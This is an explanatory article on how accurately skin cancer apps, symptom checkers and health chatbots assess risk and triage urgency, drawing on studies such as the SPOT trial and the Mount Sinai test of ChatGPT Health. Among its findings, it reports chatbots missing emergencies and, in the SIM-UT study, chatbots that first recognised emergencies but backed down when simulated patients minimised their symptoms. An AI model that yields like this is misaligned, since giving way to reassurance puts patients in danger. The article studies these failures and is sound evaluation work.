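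TeleSkin, which makes a different app called skinScan, had a stronger complaint because the review had attributed to skinScan a poor result that belonged to SkinVision's similarly named predecessor. Freeman and colleagues apologised. TeleSkin's chief executive agreed that regulators should be stricter but told Porter that the cost of certification could be too much for a young company. Skin Analytics, which sells to health services, accepted the review in its *Response* as a reminder that medical software needs high-quality clinical evidence. In 2026 it introduced DERM Zero, a smartphone tool with a CE mark in the European Union's highest risk class. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) describes DERM Zero as a tool for primary care and pharmacies, so it isn't a direct replacement for an app used at home.

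SkinVision advertises newer accuracy figures, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78%, from *Accuracy of a smartphone application* (2020). Udrea and colleagues tested the software on 285 biopsy-proven cancers and 6,000 lesions judged benign. A critical letter in a dermatology journal was titled *Sensitivity and specificity of SkinVision are likely to have been overestimated* (2020). The main reason to suspect overestimation is verification bias, which occurs when a tool's results are not all checked in the same way.

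### The cancers behind a "low risk" verdict

Suppose 10,000 people each photograph one mole, and 300 of the moles are cancers. The app has a sensitivity of 87%. Among the people with cancer, 80% of those the app warns see a doctor and get a diagnosis within the study period, compared with only 10% of those it reassures.

| App's verdict | Cancers | Diagnosed during the study |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 261 | 209 |
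| Low risk | 39 | 4 |

The researchers know of 213 cancers, and the app flagged 209 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 98%. In general,

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{Se\,v_+}{Se\,v_+ + (1-Se)\,v_-}$$

where $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the shares of cancers that doctors diagnose after a high-risk and a low-risk verdict. An app with a true sensitivity of only 60% would score 92% under the same conditions. So a study like this could make a bad app look better than a good app in an unbiased study.

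The 10% is an assumption, but reassurance from an app probably keeps many people from seeing a doctor. In a pilot study described in MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, half of 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor about a lesion said they would stay at home if the app rated it low risk.

For 90 of the 285 cancers in the 95% study, $v_-$ was zero. These were melanomas from app users who had uploaded a biopsy result, and as Freeman and colleagues point out, these users had first received a high or moderate rating from the app and a high-risk rating from a dermatologist. A melanoma that the app had called low risk could not enter this group. The new version of the app caught about 271 of the 285 cancers. If it caught all 90 of these melanomas, it caught about 181 of the other 195 cancers, or 93%, which is only slightly lower. But those 195 came from earlier clinical studies with experts' photographs,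 so they don't show how often the app misses cancers in its users' own pictures.

The 6,000 benign lesions were not biopsied. A dermatologist judged each one from a single online image, so some may have been melanomas that looked harmless. If so, the study counted the app's "low risk" ratings of them as correct.

### Deciding on the biopsy first

Researchers can keep an app from influencing who gets a biopsy by using it only after the clinical decision has been made. Sangers and colleagues did this with SkinVision in several Dutch clinics (*Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App*, 2022). They tested the app on 418 suspicious lesions and 367 benign control lesions, after a dermatologist had made a diagnosis but before the biopsy result came back. Where there was no biopsy, they used the dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference standard. SkinVision funded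 the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

The app's sensitivity for cancers and precancers was 86.9%, and its overall specificity was 70.4%. It missed 9% of the cancers and precancers on iPhones and 17% on Android phones. Specificity was 80.1% for the control lesions but 45.5% for harmless lesions that had looked suspicious, so someone with a harmless mole that looks worrying can expect a false alarm more often than not.

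The patients had a median age of 71, whereas people who used the app through a Dutch insurer were 48 on average. The study is strong evidence about older dermatology patients but weaker evidence about the people most likely to download the app.

The choice of reference standard can matter even more than the choice of patients. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* prospectively tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app's sensitivity ranged from 41% to 83%, depending on whether the researchers compared its results with biopsies or with a combined assessment by dermatologists and two other computer systems. The app also flagged 27 times as many lesions as the dermatologists did.

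### Photographs taken at home

Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application*, tested the Austrian app SkinScreener on 1,428 photographs that users had taken with their own phones. Sensitivity was 76.9% and specificity 80.9%, compared with 96.4% and 94.9% in an earlier study in a clinic. The app thus missed about 23% of suspicious lesions in users' photographs, about six times the share it missed in the clinic (under 4%).

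Photo quality probably explains part of this gap, since the home pictures were more often overexposed or spoiled by artefacts. The reference standards also differed. The researchers had no biopsies for the home photographs and used the majority view of three dermatologists looking at the same pictures. Both the app and the panel would have missed a melanoma that looked harmless in the photograph, and the app's "low risk" verdict would have counted as correct. The researchers also excluded blurred pictures and pictures of hairy skin or lesions in skin folds, all of which real users will take.

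The app called 71 lesions low risk that the panel considered suspicious. A senior dermatologist, who knew the app's verdicts, looked at these again and sided with the app on 22. Removing those 22 would raise sensitivity to about 83%. The researchers rightly kept 76.9% as their main result, because nobody had looked again at the 907 lesions that both the app and the panel considered harmless, where a second look could only have found more misses. (Two of the four researchers worked for the app's maker, one during the study and one afterwards.)

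The drop in sensitivity from clinic to home seems to be common. *From ABCD to AI*, a review and test of AI for melanoma screening, notes that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% in retrospective studies often struggle to reach 80% with lay users.

### Following users through insurance claims

Taking a biopsy of every harmless-looking mole would be unethical and expensive. One alternative is to examine the same moles again later. In the earlier clinic study of SkinScreener, dermatologists waited six months and then re-examined the atypical moles they had not removed. This matches each diagnosis to the right mole, but patients have to come back, and a slow-growing cancer may not have changed much in six months.

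Researchers can also link each user's verdicts from the app to insurance claims or a cancer registry and search for later diagnoses. They can then find cancers diagnosed after a "low risk" verdict even if the user never contacts the developer again.

Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, studied SkinVision on a large scale after a Dutch insurer offered it free to 2.2 million adults in 2019. A third party linked the app's records to insurance claims under pseudonyms. The researchers matched 18,960 users to 56,880 non-users by age, sex, medical history and other characteristics. They counted users as "low risk" if neither the software nor the company's dermatologists had ever rated them high risk. The dermatologists reviewed every picture and changed 2.8% of the software's low ratings to high, so the study measured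 the software and dermatologist review together.

Dividing the number of claims among the matched non-users by three gives the number to expect among the users.

| Users | People | People with a skin cancer claim | Expected from non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one high-risk rating | 7,041 | 442 | 286 |
| Only low-risk ratings | 11,919 | 331 | 309 |

Of the 773 users with a cancer claim, 331 (43%) had received only low-risk ratings. The claims identify the person and not the mole, so 43% is not the app's miss rate. Someone may have photographed a harmless spot on the arm and had a cancer on the back. Dermatologists and family doctors interviewed for *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population* worried about this, since an app examines only the lesion that the user chooses. However, the low-risk group had about as many cancers as similar people who had never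 used the app, so receiving only low-risk ratings did not indicate a lower risk of skin cancer.

Linkage finds cancers that a study of biopsies would miss, but it can't show whether the app assessed the same lesion that was later diagnosed. The Dutch claims also lacked the type and stage of each cancer, so the researchers couldn't separate melanomas from basal cell carcinomas. A cancer registry usually records the type, stage and part of the body, although many registries leave out basal cell carcinoma. The length of follow-up is also a compromise, because some cancers the app missed will still be undiagnosed after one year, while some of those recorded by five years will have started after the photograph.

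### More cancers or more worry

Among users, 6.0% had a claim for a cancer or precancer, compared with 4.6% of non-users. The difference was larger for moles and other benign growths, at 5.9% compared with 1.7%. About 270 more users had a claim for a cancer or precancer than expected from the non-users' rate, and about 800 more had one for a benign growth. The health system spent €2,567 for each additional cancer or precancer, including €1,843 on benign growths.

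On the favourable reading, the app sent people to doctors who found their cancers earlier. The claims data give this some support, since nearly all the additional cancers were among users with a high-risk rating. Users and non-users also had similar claims for unrelated skin problems, such as varicose veins.

Alternatively, people who already had a worrying mole may have been more likely to install the app. In that case, many would have gone to a doctor anyway, and the app would have flagged the worst moles without causing anyone's diagnosis. Even users with only low-risk ratings had about twice the expected claims for benign lesions, which the app's advice can hardly explain. Matching people on age and medical history can't remove differences in how worried they are.

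*The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* reports the SPOT trial, which randomly assigned 19,009 Dutch volunteers to free access to SkinVision or usual care. After a year, 2.7% of the app group and 2.3% of the control group had skin cancer, a difference of 0.4 percentage points with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.85). Insurance claims for benign lesions were clearly more common in the app group (3.9% compared with 2.6%), and the average cost per person was higher (€63 compared with €47). The insurer and SkinVision paid for the trial.

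If the difference in cancers is real, the app led to about three additional people with benign claims for each additional person with cancer, much as in the claims study. Anyone who considers a missed cancer more than three times as bad as a needless visit would accept that tradeoff. If the app found no additional cancers, its false alarms couldn't be justified, no matter how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless visit. We can't yet tell from the trial which is true.

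The study provides even less evidence about deaths. Doctors diagnosed melanoma in 0.26% of the app group and 0.31% of the control group, or roughly 30 and 24 people. By a rough calculation, these numbers are compatible with anything from two fewer melanomas found per 1,000 people in the app group to one more.

The lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee, had expected the app to find more cancers and said the team was "a bit flabbergasted." She suspects that joining a study about skin cancer prompted people in the control group to have their moles checked. Doctors diagnosed a cancer or precancer in 6.7% of the volunteers, compared with 2.4% of people who had ignored the invitation to join. That gap is much larger than the one between users and non-users in the claims study, so self-selection could explain that study's entire result. The researchers plan to follow the volunteers for longer, but they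 gave the control group the app after the first year, which will make later differences harder to interpret.

### Chatbots shown a mole

General chatbots now do the same job without a dedicated app. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* tested two of them on ordinary clinical photographs and on images from a dermoscope, a lit magnifier that dermatologists use. ("Nevi" are moles.)

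| Chatbot | Photographs: sensitivity, specificity | Dermoscope images: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.6%, 79.4% | 96.5%, 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6%, 90.6% | 56.4%, 98.8% |

On the photographs, the two chatbots had almost the same average of sensitivity and specificity, but Gemini missed about twice as many melanomas. At least one of them recognised the melanoma in 96.2% of cases, so a user could reduce the risk of a miss by asking both and acting on a warning from either. That rule would have a specificity between 70% and 79%. Both chatbots missed nearly 4% of the melanomas, compared with the 2% or so expected if their errors had been independent, so some melanomas are evidently hard for both to recognise.

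The question and the pictures can affect accuracy as much as the model does. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo*, the same ChatGPT-4o caught 96.8% of melanomas but also called 81.6% of the other lesions melanoma, which is little better than calling every lesion melanoma. When the question called for a choice between "melanoma" and "not melanoma", 25% of the harmless lesions were classified correctly, compared with only 7% for a more open question.

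*Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a 2026 review, reports that the best accuracy of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 at detecting and classifying basal cell carcinoma ranged from about 50% to 75%, depending on the model and type of image. Their developers have since released stronger models. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* covers a clinical study in which a recent AI model had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for physicians, but expert dermatologists caught the largest share of cancers.

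### Darker skin

Dermatologists classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). All 381 patients in the comparison of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini had types I to III. Kränke and colleagues excluded patients with types V and VI, and SkinScreener's developers had trained it only on types I to IV. The sensitivities from these studies therefore don't apply to people with dark skin, whose melanomas may look different and often appear on the palms, soles or under the nails.

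Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested ChatGPT and three skin apps on 102 images with a range of skin tones. Half of the images showed malignant lesions. If a third of those 51 images showed dark skin, an app that caught all 17 cancers could still miss up to 16% of cancers on dark skin in wider use (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

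## Written-case tests of symptom checkers and health chatbots

Researchers test symptom checkers and chatbots mainly with vignettes, short written patient cases whose correct level of urgency they settle in advance. They use vignettes because advice on whether a pain can wait is harder to check than a skin app's assessment of a mole, which a biopsy can show to be right or wrong. The right advice depends on what anyone could have known when the person asked, so a chest pain that turns out to be indigestion may still have warranted an ambulance.

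### How a vignette test works

Clinicians usually write the cases, though some testers adapt real consultations or have a language model write them under a clinician's supervision. Doctors then decide how urgent each case is, and their judgment serves as the reference standard, though it is less reliable than a biopsy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians sorted 112 psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

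A traditional symptom checker asks questions, so the tester has to answer them from the vignette and guess whenever the vignette doesn't mention a symptom. With a chatbot, the tester usually pastes in the whole case as one message. This is quicker, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot asks the right questions.

A symptom checker's advice is easy to score because it usually ends with one of a few fixed levels of urgency. A chatbot writes paragraphs, so the tester can either make it choose from lettered options or let it answer freely and have a clinician or another language model assign the level. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, give an example that is hard to score. They told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. It advised sitting down and sipping water, gave a long list of symptoms that would call for dialing 911, and ended with several questions. A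 tester has to score that answer as self-care advice, an emergency warning or a request for information.

### The first audits of symptom checkers

In 2015, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, split equally among emergencies, less urgent cases that needed a doctor and cases that needed only self-care. The checkers gave appropriate advice in 57% of tests overall, with rates of 80% for emergencies, 55% for less urgent cases and 33% for self-care cases. They missed the emergency in the other 20% of emergency tests, and in most self-care tests they recommended seeing a doctor.

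Schmieding and colleagues repeated the audit five years later with 22 checkers and published the results in 2022. Overall accuracy had barely changed, so it did not reflect that the checkers had become less cautious and now missed more than 40% of emergencies.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study that found 2% counted only advice that could cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools. The under-triage rates are shares of all cases assessed, most of which were probably not emergencies, so they can't be compared with Schmieding's 40%.

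### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began the best-known test of a health chatbot so far, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, for a total of 60 vignettes.

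The researchers presented every vignette in 16 forms, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included somebody's misleading opinion, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious. This produced 960 replies, each in a new conversation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first.

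Three of the researchers, all physicians, set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), though one of them had compiled the guidelines for the others. The results below are for the half of the vignettes for which they accepted only one level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Replies | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
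| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot sent nobody with a home-care complaint to the emergency department. Most of its overly urgent replies recommended a scheduled appointment, which is a fairly minor error. When the chatbot had only symptoms and history, 95% of replies were too urgent, compared with 34% when it also had findings such as test results. It always advised staying at home for a sore throat with a negative strep test, but without the test result it advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 replies. Few people at home have a strep result, so the 95% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

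For the other 30 vignettes, the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. Nearly all the chatbot's replies matched one of them, but where both "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now" were acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. These cases included appendicitis and a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. If only "emergency department now" had been acceptable in these cases, the miss rate would have been about 70% instead of 52%.

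### Two patients behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients. One is a 36-year-old man whose asthma attack has continued despite four uses of his inhaler. The other is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot missed the emergency in 28 of 32 replies about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. Each time, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

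The explanations that came with the wrong advice often mentioned the danger. In the asthma case, the chatbot described raised carbon dioxide in the blood as an early sign of poor ventilation, then cited the man's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the other case, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but treated it as non-urgent. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it may have confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar.

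After a referee objected to having only four emergency vignettes, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. The researchers ran these tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the others, so OpenAI may have changed the product by then. They concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to develop. That fits their results, but two patients provide little evidence for a general rule.

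The 52% rests on too little data to give a useful confidence interval. The 64 replies are 32 about each of two patients, and by the formula for effective sample size they carry about as much information as three independent emergencies. Treating the replies as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 63%, which is too narrow. The supplement's counts show that the choice of patients matters more than anything else.

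| Emergencies included | Replies missed |
|---|---|
| Asthma only | 88% |
| Asthma and ketoacidosis (the published figure) | 52% |
| All six emergencies | 17% |
| Ketoacidosis only | 16% |
| Ketoacidosis and stroke | 8% |

None of these is the miss rate for emergencies in general, which would depend on the emergencies people bring to the chatbot. *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* with its referees' reports, and one referee noted that if the 16 variations hardly affect the answers, the chatbot "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the small sample limits precision but said the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. If their label for the asthma case is right, the chatbot has a serious fault whatever its overall miss rate, because it turns that patient away from hospital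 almost every time.

### A friend's opinion and the crisis banner

The study also found that misleading opinions could sway the chatbot. In the borderline cases, its advice shifted to a different level in 32 of 240 replies when the message included such an opinion and in 8 of 240 when it did not, a difference of ten percentage points. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

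This result does not clearly show that a reassuring friend makes the chatbot less cautious, although news reports often implied it. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark than without one (15 of 112 replies compared with 20), but chance could explain the difference.

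Another part of the study concerned a banner that ChatGPT displays with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, again in two versions and 16 forms. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 replies. For a 27-year-old who had a method in mind, it appeared every time when the message contained only his symptoms and never when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk. (The written replies still told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.)

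In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts are much better evidence that the alerts were inconsistent than that they were inverted. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 replies to those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 replies to someone with passive thoughts. All 23 banners in the group with no method came from a single scenario.

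Even so, a safeguard is unreliable if it disappears when somebody adds a blood test. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a related weakness in what chatbots write. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies that called for one, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI disputed the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company argued in Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single message. It added that only a limited number of people had access so far. Mount Sinai had put the number at about 40 million a day in its press release, but that figure was for ChatGPT as a whole, and Axios had reported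 it two days before ChatGPT Health existed.

Two of the referees had raised similar concerns. One wrote that real users would send wordier and less organised messages and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The other thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy vignettes probably make the test easier. They argued that if the chatbot misses half of emergencies when it has all the facts, it is unlikely to do better with fewer. But a chatbot in conversation can ask for the missing facts, and their prompt did not allow questions. OpenAI's objection therefore holds only if chatbots ask the right questions and act on the answers.

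### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-tested the basic version of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient is a white man and there is no misleading remark or obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ran each case twice. They first used the original prompt, then rewrote the cases as a patient might put them, without changing the facts, and asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter. Two language models judged the urgency of the advice in each free-text answer.

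Across all 60 vignettes, the format made little difference. The six models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of replies to the original prompt, 78.7% of free answers and 84.4% of single-letter answers. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same vignettes. The format made more difference in the four emergency vignettes. The table shows the share of replies to them that were scored as misses.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
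|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 81% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free answers were scored as missing as many emergencies as ChatGPT Health had. The judges scored every miss as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the models' advice was more urgent. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. A patient without a meter who followed this advice would end up in the right place. For asthma, the models advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The scale had no level for "today",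 so the judges assigned such answers to the next less urgent level.

A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies considered those on these two cases safe and appropriate. The physician also doubted that a man who can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay. One reviewer can't overrule three physicians who worked from guidelines, but 28 of the 33 original misses count as misses only if this man needed emergency care.

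Answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each model the same facts 25 times in each of two answer formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The first version of the paper attributed the failures to format, "not model capability". After the 60-vignette test, the researchers withdrew the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage failures.

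*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found the same inconsistency in smaller, openly available models. Multiple choice improved the accuracy of two of them and lowered that of the smallest. Shuffling which letter stood for which advice restored the smallest model's accuracy to its free-text level, so the drop evidently came from the letters rather than the medical content.

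Format can't explain the whole gap between the first two columns of the table, because the prompt was the same in both. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and may have been worse at this task. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it missed only one of the four emergencies (25%) in their basic form. That figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because its only correct reply in 16 to the symptoms-only asthma case happened to be on the basic form.

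In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the benchmark to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. Two of them had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence missed the emergency in 12.5% of its replies to emergency cases: a quarter of the replies to cases with symptoms only and none of the replies to cases with findings.

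In re-tests, the 52% figure has not held up for chatbots in general, or even for one set of models across different formats. The failure on the asthma patient without test results recurred in every format, if one accepts that he needed an emergency department. The re-tests used other products, so they can't show whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem in ChatGPT Health.

### Whether chatbots ask, and whether they hold firm

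Free answers are closer to real use, but each is still a reply to a single message. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% contained a direct question, but the test ended before anyone could reply. The researchers call for tests with scripted patient replies, and consider the lack of such tests the most important gap in this research, including their own.

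CARE-Bench partly simulates a conversation. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from real and simulated consultations so that the patient reveals the facts in up to three stages, and they scored the advice at each stage. When the right response was to ask for more information, only 19% of replies across 11 models did so. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, 33.5% did. More often the models recommended a non-urgent appointment. This weakens OpenAI's argument somewhat, because follow-up questions can't improve the advice if the chatbot doesn't ask them. However, the models received everything the patient had said so far as one message rather than holding a real conversation, and a length limit may have cut off some answers.

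*SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots in full conversations with simulated patients: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes and lifestyle coaching in Kenya, and one for a respiratory programme in India. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but backed down when the patients minimised their symptoms. A single-message test would have recorded a success. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for a similar effect using cases in which friends reassured the patient, but here the patient applies the pressure, after the chatbot has already given the right advice.

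OpenAI's own benchmark, HealthBench, includes emergency referral among its themes. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain in their reply to the referees that 262 physicians listed types of situation, which then became 5,000 synthetic conversations. HealthBench scores replies against criteria for a good answer. Hua and colleagues object that a reply can satisfy such criteria and still reassure, refer or raise the alarm at the wrong moment. Counting missed emergencies separately would address part of that objection.

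### Models released later in 2026

Several tests cover newer models. Their miss rates are mostly well below 52%, but they used different cases and different definitions of an emergency.

| Test | Model | Emergency or high-risk cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |
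| CARE-Bench, no instruction | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 51 (16%) |
| CARE-Bench, no instruction | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 of 51 (20%) |

The respiratory results come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. With 50 replies, ChatGPT-5.5's true miss rate could be from about 2% to 19%, even if the replies were independent. Same-day care counts as urgent in CARE-Bench, so "be seen today" would be correct there. The judges in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study scored that answer as a miss.

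A short instruction changed the CARE-Bench results unpredictably. It reduced GPT-5.5's urgent misses from 8 to 5, but the model also recommended professional care in 57% of the cases that did not yet need it, up from 43%. The same instruction raised Gemini Flash Lite's urgent misses from 3 to 10. Developers who adjust a chatbot's hidden instructions may therefore unintentionally make it less safe, and would find out only by counting misses separately.

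The psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues has much better coverage of emergencies, with 28 distinct ones. Fifteen chatbots, most of them released between March 2025 and March 2026, missed 23 of 415 emergency cases, or 5.5%. The confidence interval still runs from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the researchers allowed for repeated use of the same cases and the same chatbots. In every miss, the chatbot recommended care within 24–48 hours. Its explanation often acknowledged that the patient was deteriorating badly but pointed to the absence of a familiar warning sign such as active suicidal intent, much as ChatGPT Health had relied on the asthma patient's full sentences. (Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.)

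These chatbots' pattern of errors was almost the opposite of ChatGPT Health's. They were right about 94% of emergencies but only 20% of cases that needed attention within a week, and 763 of their 786 errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to raise the most false alarms. They all ranked the cases by urgency in much the same way, so much of the difference between them came from their thresholds for each urgency level. Relabelling each chatbot's levels to correct for its bias raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% without reducing sensitivity to emergencies. The researchers fitted the new labels to other messages about the same cases, so the gain might be smaller with new patients.

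The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. They reported high confidence in 96% of the psychiatric replies, including all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's confidence had averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and within a given vignette, its confidence did not predict whether its answer was correct.

### Real patients and real prevalence

Emergencies make up a far larger share of vignette tests than of everyday use. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care, and the models were right 89% of the time. If a chatbot with 90% sensitivity and specificity took a test with that mix, 9 in 10 of its emergency warnings would be right and 1 in 10 of its "can wait" verdicts would be wrong. If only 1% of real questions concerned emergencies, about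 1 in 12 warnings would be right and about 1 in 890 "can wait" verdicts would be wrong, but the chatbot would still miss 1,000 emergencies per million questions.

Vignettes also contain information that real patients leave out. The messages in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed to judge the urgency. A frightened person may type ten words, omit the most important symptom or describe it in a way no doctor would. In the part of CARE-Bench that Hua and colleagues analysed by stage, the models gave the right response 47% of the time across all stages and 59% at the final stage, when they had all the facts, though the two figures also cover different mixes of urgent and minor cases. Even these simulated patients cooperated and eventually supplied the missing facts.

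Vignette tests also count every correct warning as a danger averted, whether or not a real patient would act on it. In one study in the systematic review of primary care tools, 53% of the patients whose cases the tool classified as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have had good reasons, and the tool may have been wrong about others. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, considers performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" for these tools. An Oxford randomised trial came closer to real-world conditions by giving chatbots to members of the public, who often left out symptoms or misapplied correct advice.

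## Experiments on how people use and trust the advice

People may ignore a tool's correct warning, or escape harm from a false "safe" because they don't believe it. The tool's sensitivity alone can therefore differ from the sensitivity of the tool and its user together, and in experiments with members of the public, the difference can be large.

### From the tool's verdict to the user's action

Let *Se* be the tool's sensitivity, *a* the share of people who act on a correct warning, and *b* the share who protect themselves anyway after a false "safe". The share of dangers that lead to action, which we can call the combined sensitivity, is

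$$Se \times a + (1-Se) \times b$$

Suppose a chatbot flags 95% of emergencies, 80% of the people it warns go to hospital, and 10% of those it falsely reassures go anyway. The combined sensitivity is 0.760 + 0.005, or about 77%. The chatbot misses one emergency in 20, but nearly one in four patients with emergencies stays at home, most of them despite a correct warning.

| Tool's sensitivity | Act on a correct warning | Act despite a false "safe" | Dangers that lead to action |
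|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 100% | 80% | – | 80% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |

With these users, even a perfect tool would improve the result by less than four percentage points. The last row shows that a less sensitive tool can protect more people if they believe its warnings.

This complicates the earlier choice between mushroom tools A and B. About one in three of A's warnings is right, but only one in nine of B's, and users who keep throwing away good mushrooms may start ignoring warnings. If A's users heed 90% of its warnings and B's heed fewer than 83%, A prevents more poisonings despite its lower sensitivity.

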